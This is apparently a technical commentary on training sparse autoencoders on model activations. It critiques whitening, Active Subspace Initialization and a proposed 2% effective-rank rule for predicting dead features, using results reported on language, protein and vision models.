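### What whitening does to the loss

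If an SAE is trained to reconstruct whitened activations, its loss weights every direction equally. Suppose two directions have variances of 1,000 and 1, and the SAE misses a tenth of the variance in each. The errors add 100 and 0.1 to the loss on the original activations, but 0.1 each on whitened activations. Simon and colleagues consider this a drawback because the high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth separating into features.

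Against this, they cite *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) as finding that the reweighted loss improves feature quality. But Sarawatula and Klindt describe reversing the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, so the loss has its original weights. They nevertheless write in their discussion that the method gives equal importance to all directions, which may explain the misreading. If their description of the method is right, the benefit came from whitening the encoder's input and applying the sparsity constraint in the whitened space.

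They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, and scored them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The averages were:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
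| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a single feature can classify texts. The next two measures test whether switching off a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact. Reconstruction, measured by explained variance, became slightly worse in both designs.

For TopK SAEs, only the improvement in sparse probing was statistically significant, so the case for whitening them rests mostly on that measure. Whitening improved ReLU SAEs on all three tests of their features, but on the two tests that involve switching features off, whitened ReLU SAEs still scored lower than ordinary TopK SAEs.

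The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of whitening from that of centring. Whitening begins by subtracting the mean, whereas the ordinary SAE that Sarawatula and Klindt describe encodes the activations without subtracting anything. They do not report dead features, and they did not test protein, genomic or vision models. Their results are a reason to try whitening on language models, but don't show whether a whitened SAE on Evo1 would learn better features or use much of its dictionary to represent noise.

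One way to find out is to measure how much the weak directions matter to the model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B by keeping only the strongest components of a layer's activations and measuring how well the model still predicted text. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 39% of the components for an attention layer's output and 97% for the residual stream. Simon and colleagues report no such test for Evo1.

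### Active Subspace Initialization

One remedy is to choose better starting directions for the features, which changes neither the data nor the loss. Wang and colleagues developed a method for this, Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), for SAEs on attention outputs, the vectors that attention layers add to the residual stream. They found that in several language models these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with around 90% for the residual stream. They attribute the lower rank largely to the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads.

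These percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues apply the same formula to standard deviations instead of variances, which makes the shares more equal. For the four-component example, their version gives 3.6 instead of 2.6.

ASI starts from random decoder directions and projects them onto the first d_init principal components, 768 of 4,096 by default. Each encoder row then starts as a copy of its decoder column. With 32,768 features, this left the following numbers dead after training:

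| Model and layer | Ordinary TopK | With AuxK | With ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 |

AuxK left fewer dead features on three of the five layers, but ASI gave the lowest reconstruction error on all five. Projecting the features onto a random subspace made the results worse, so the gain depends on using the directions where the activations vary. A blind rating showed no significant difference in interpretability between features with and without ASI.

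In an SAE with 1 million features on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 87% of the features were dead with the ordinary method. ASI alone reduced the number but left more dead features than AuxK did. When Wang and colleagues combined ASI with SparseAdam, the optimiser that skips updates for inactive features, fewer than 1% were dead. SparseAdam must therefore have contributed much of the improvement at this size, which fits their view that stale averages in Adam are a separate cause of feature death.

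Even on language models, ASI made little difference on a residual stream layer, where the variance was already well spread. It also failed when training began with many active features per token and reduced the number gradually. Wang and colleagues observed that features drift out of the chosen subspace during this reduction. They suggest training on a reduced set of principal components until the number of active features is low enough, then continuing in the full space.

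### Whether low rank explains the deaths on attention outputs

The deaths that Wang and colleagues studied probably have a different cause from those on Evo1. Their attention outputs have effective ranks of about 2,350 to 2,650, and a few dozen equal directions are already enough to give most features a chance at initialisation. Even with 1 million features and k = 50, a feature needs a score only about 3.9 standard deviations above zero to enter the top k. The largest of 10 million normally distributed signals would be about 5.2 standard deviations above zero. If the activations have no large mean offset, few features should be born dead. (This estimate is not in either paper.)

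Their own measurements also show that effective rank leaves much of the variation in dead features unexplained. With 32,768 features and k = 32, an SAE on the residual stream had 46% dead features at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although the two layers have almost the same effective rank. Wang and colleagues say they have established a strong correlation but not the causal mechanism, and mention optimisation and competition between features as possible explanations.

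A mean offset is another possible cause. Their SAEs start with both biases at zero, and they do not report the size of the mean. ASI could reduce the effect of an offset, though it was not designed to. If μ points in a random direction, projecting the features onto 768 of 4,096 components shrinks the shifts μ causes to about 43% of their original size on average. The signals stay nearly the same if those components hold most of the variance. Comparing ASI with mean-centring on the same attention outputs would show how much of ASI's benefit comes from reducing the offset's effect.

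### Why the method degenerates on Evo1

On Evo1, four of the first 768 components account for 99% of the variance, and the other 764 account for almost none. Features projected onto all 768 therefore compete as unequally as before. Simon and colleagues found that ASI produced low death rates on this layer only when d_init was 1 or 2.

With d_init = 1, every feature starts as the first principal component or its opposite, so the dictionary contains thousands of copies of two directions. With d_init = 2, all the features start in one plane. Their scores are similar enough for most of them to fire on some token, but the starting dictionary covers only two of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. The low death rate is misleading because it comes from making the features nearly interchangeable.

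Training might spread the features out again. The gradient on an encoder row contains the whole activation vector, so a live feature can leave the plane. But leaving it reduces the loss only slightly when most of the variance lies there, and Simon and colleagues report no training run that tests this. They still suggest ASI for low-rank layers where changing the loss is undesirable, with d_init near the effective rank. For Evo1 that is about 3, only about one dimension more than a plane.

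### The 2% rule

Simon and colleagues propose measuring the effective rank on a batch of activations to decide which layers need more than centring. They say that if the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions, centring leaves many features dead and whitening is the better choice.

The rule is based on 19 layers, the worst one from each model. Eight fall below the 2% threshold, and five of those have more than 20% dead features after centring. The other three, in DINOv2-L, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and ProGen2-large, have at most 2.3% dead features. All 11 layers above the threshold have at most 1%. The rule catches every problem layer in this sample, but three of its eight warnings are false. A threshold of 1.5% would have given only one false warning, though any threshold chosen on these 19 layers needs to be tested on others.

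There is also little reason to express the threshold as a percentage, since adding dimensions that never vary would lower the percentage without changing which features win. The competition depends more on the effective rank itself, which ranges from about 3 to 31 in the five problem layers, but this rank does not predict the death rate closely. DINOv3-7B's first layer has an effective rank of about 5. Five directions of equal variance would leave well over half of the features dead, but the measured share is 23.5%. Layers with the same effective rank can differ in how often a token points away from the dominant components.

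Counting the dead features directly avoids these problems. This requires a single pass over about 100,000 tokens with an untrained SAE whose bias is set to the geometric median. The count gives the death rate for the dictionary size and k that the trained SAE will use.
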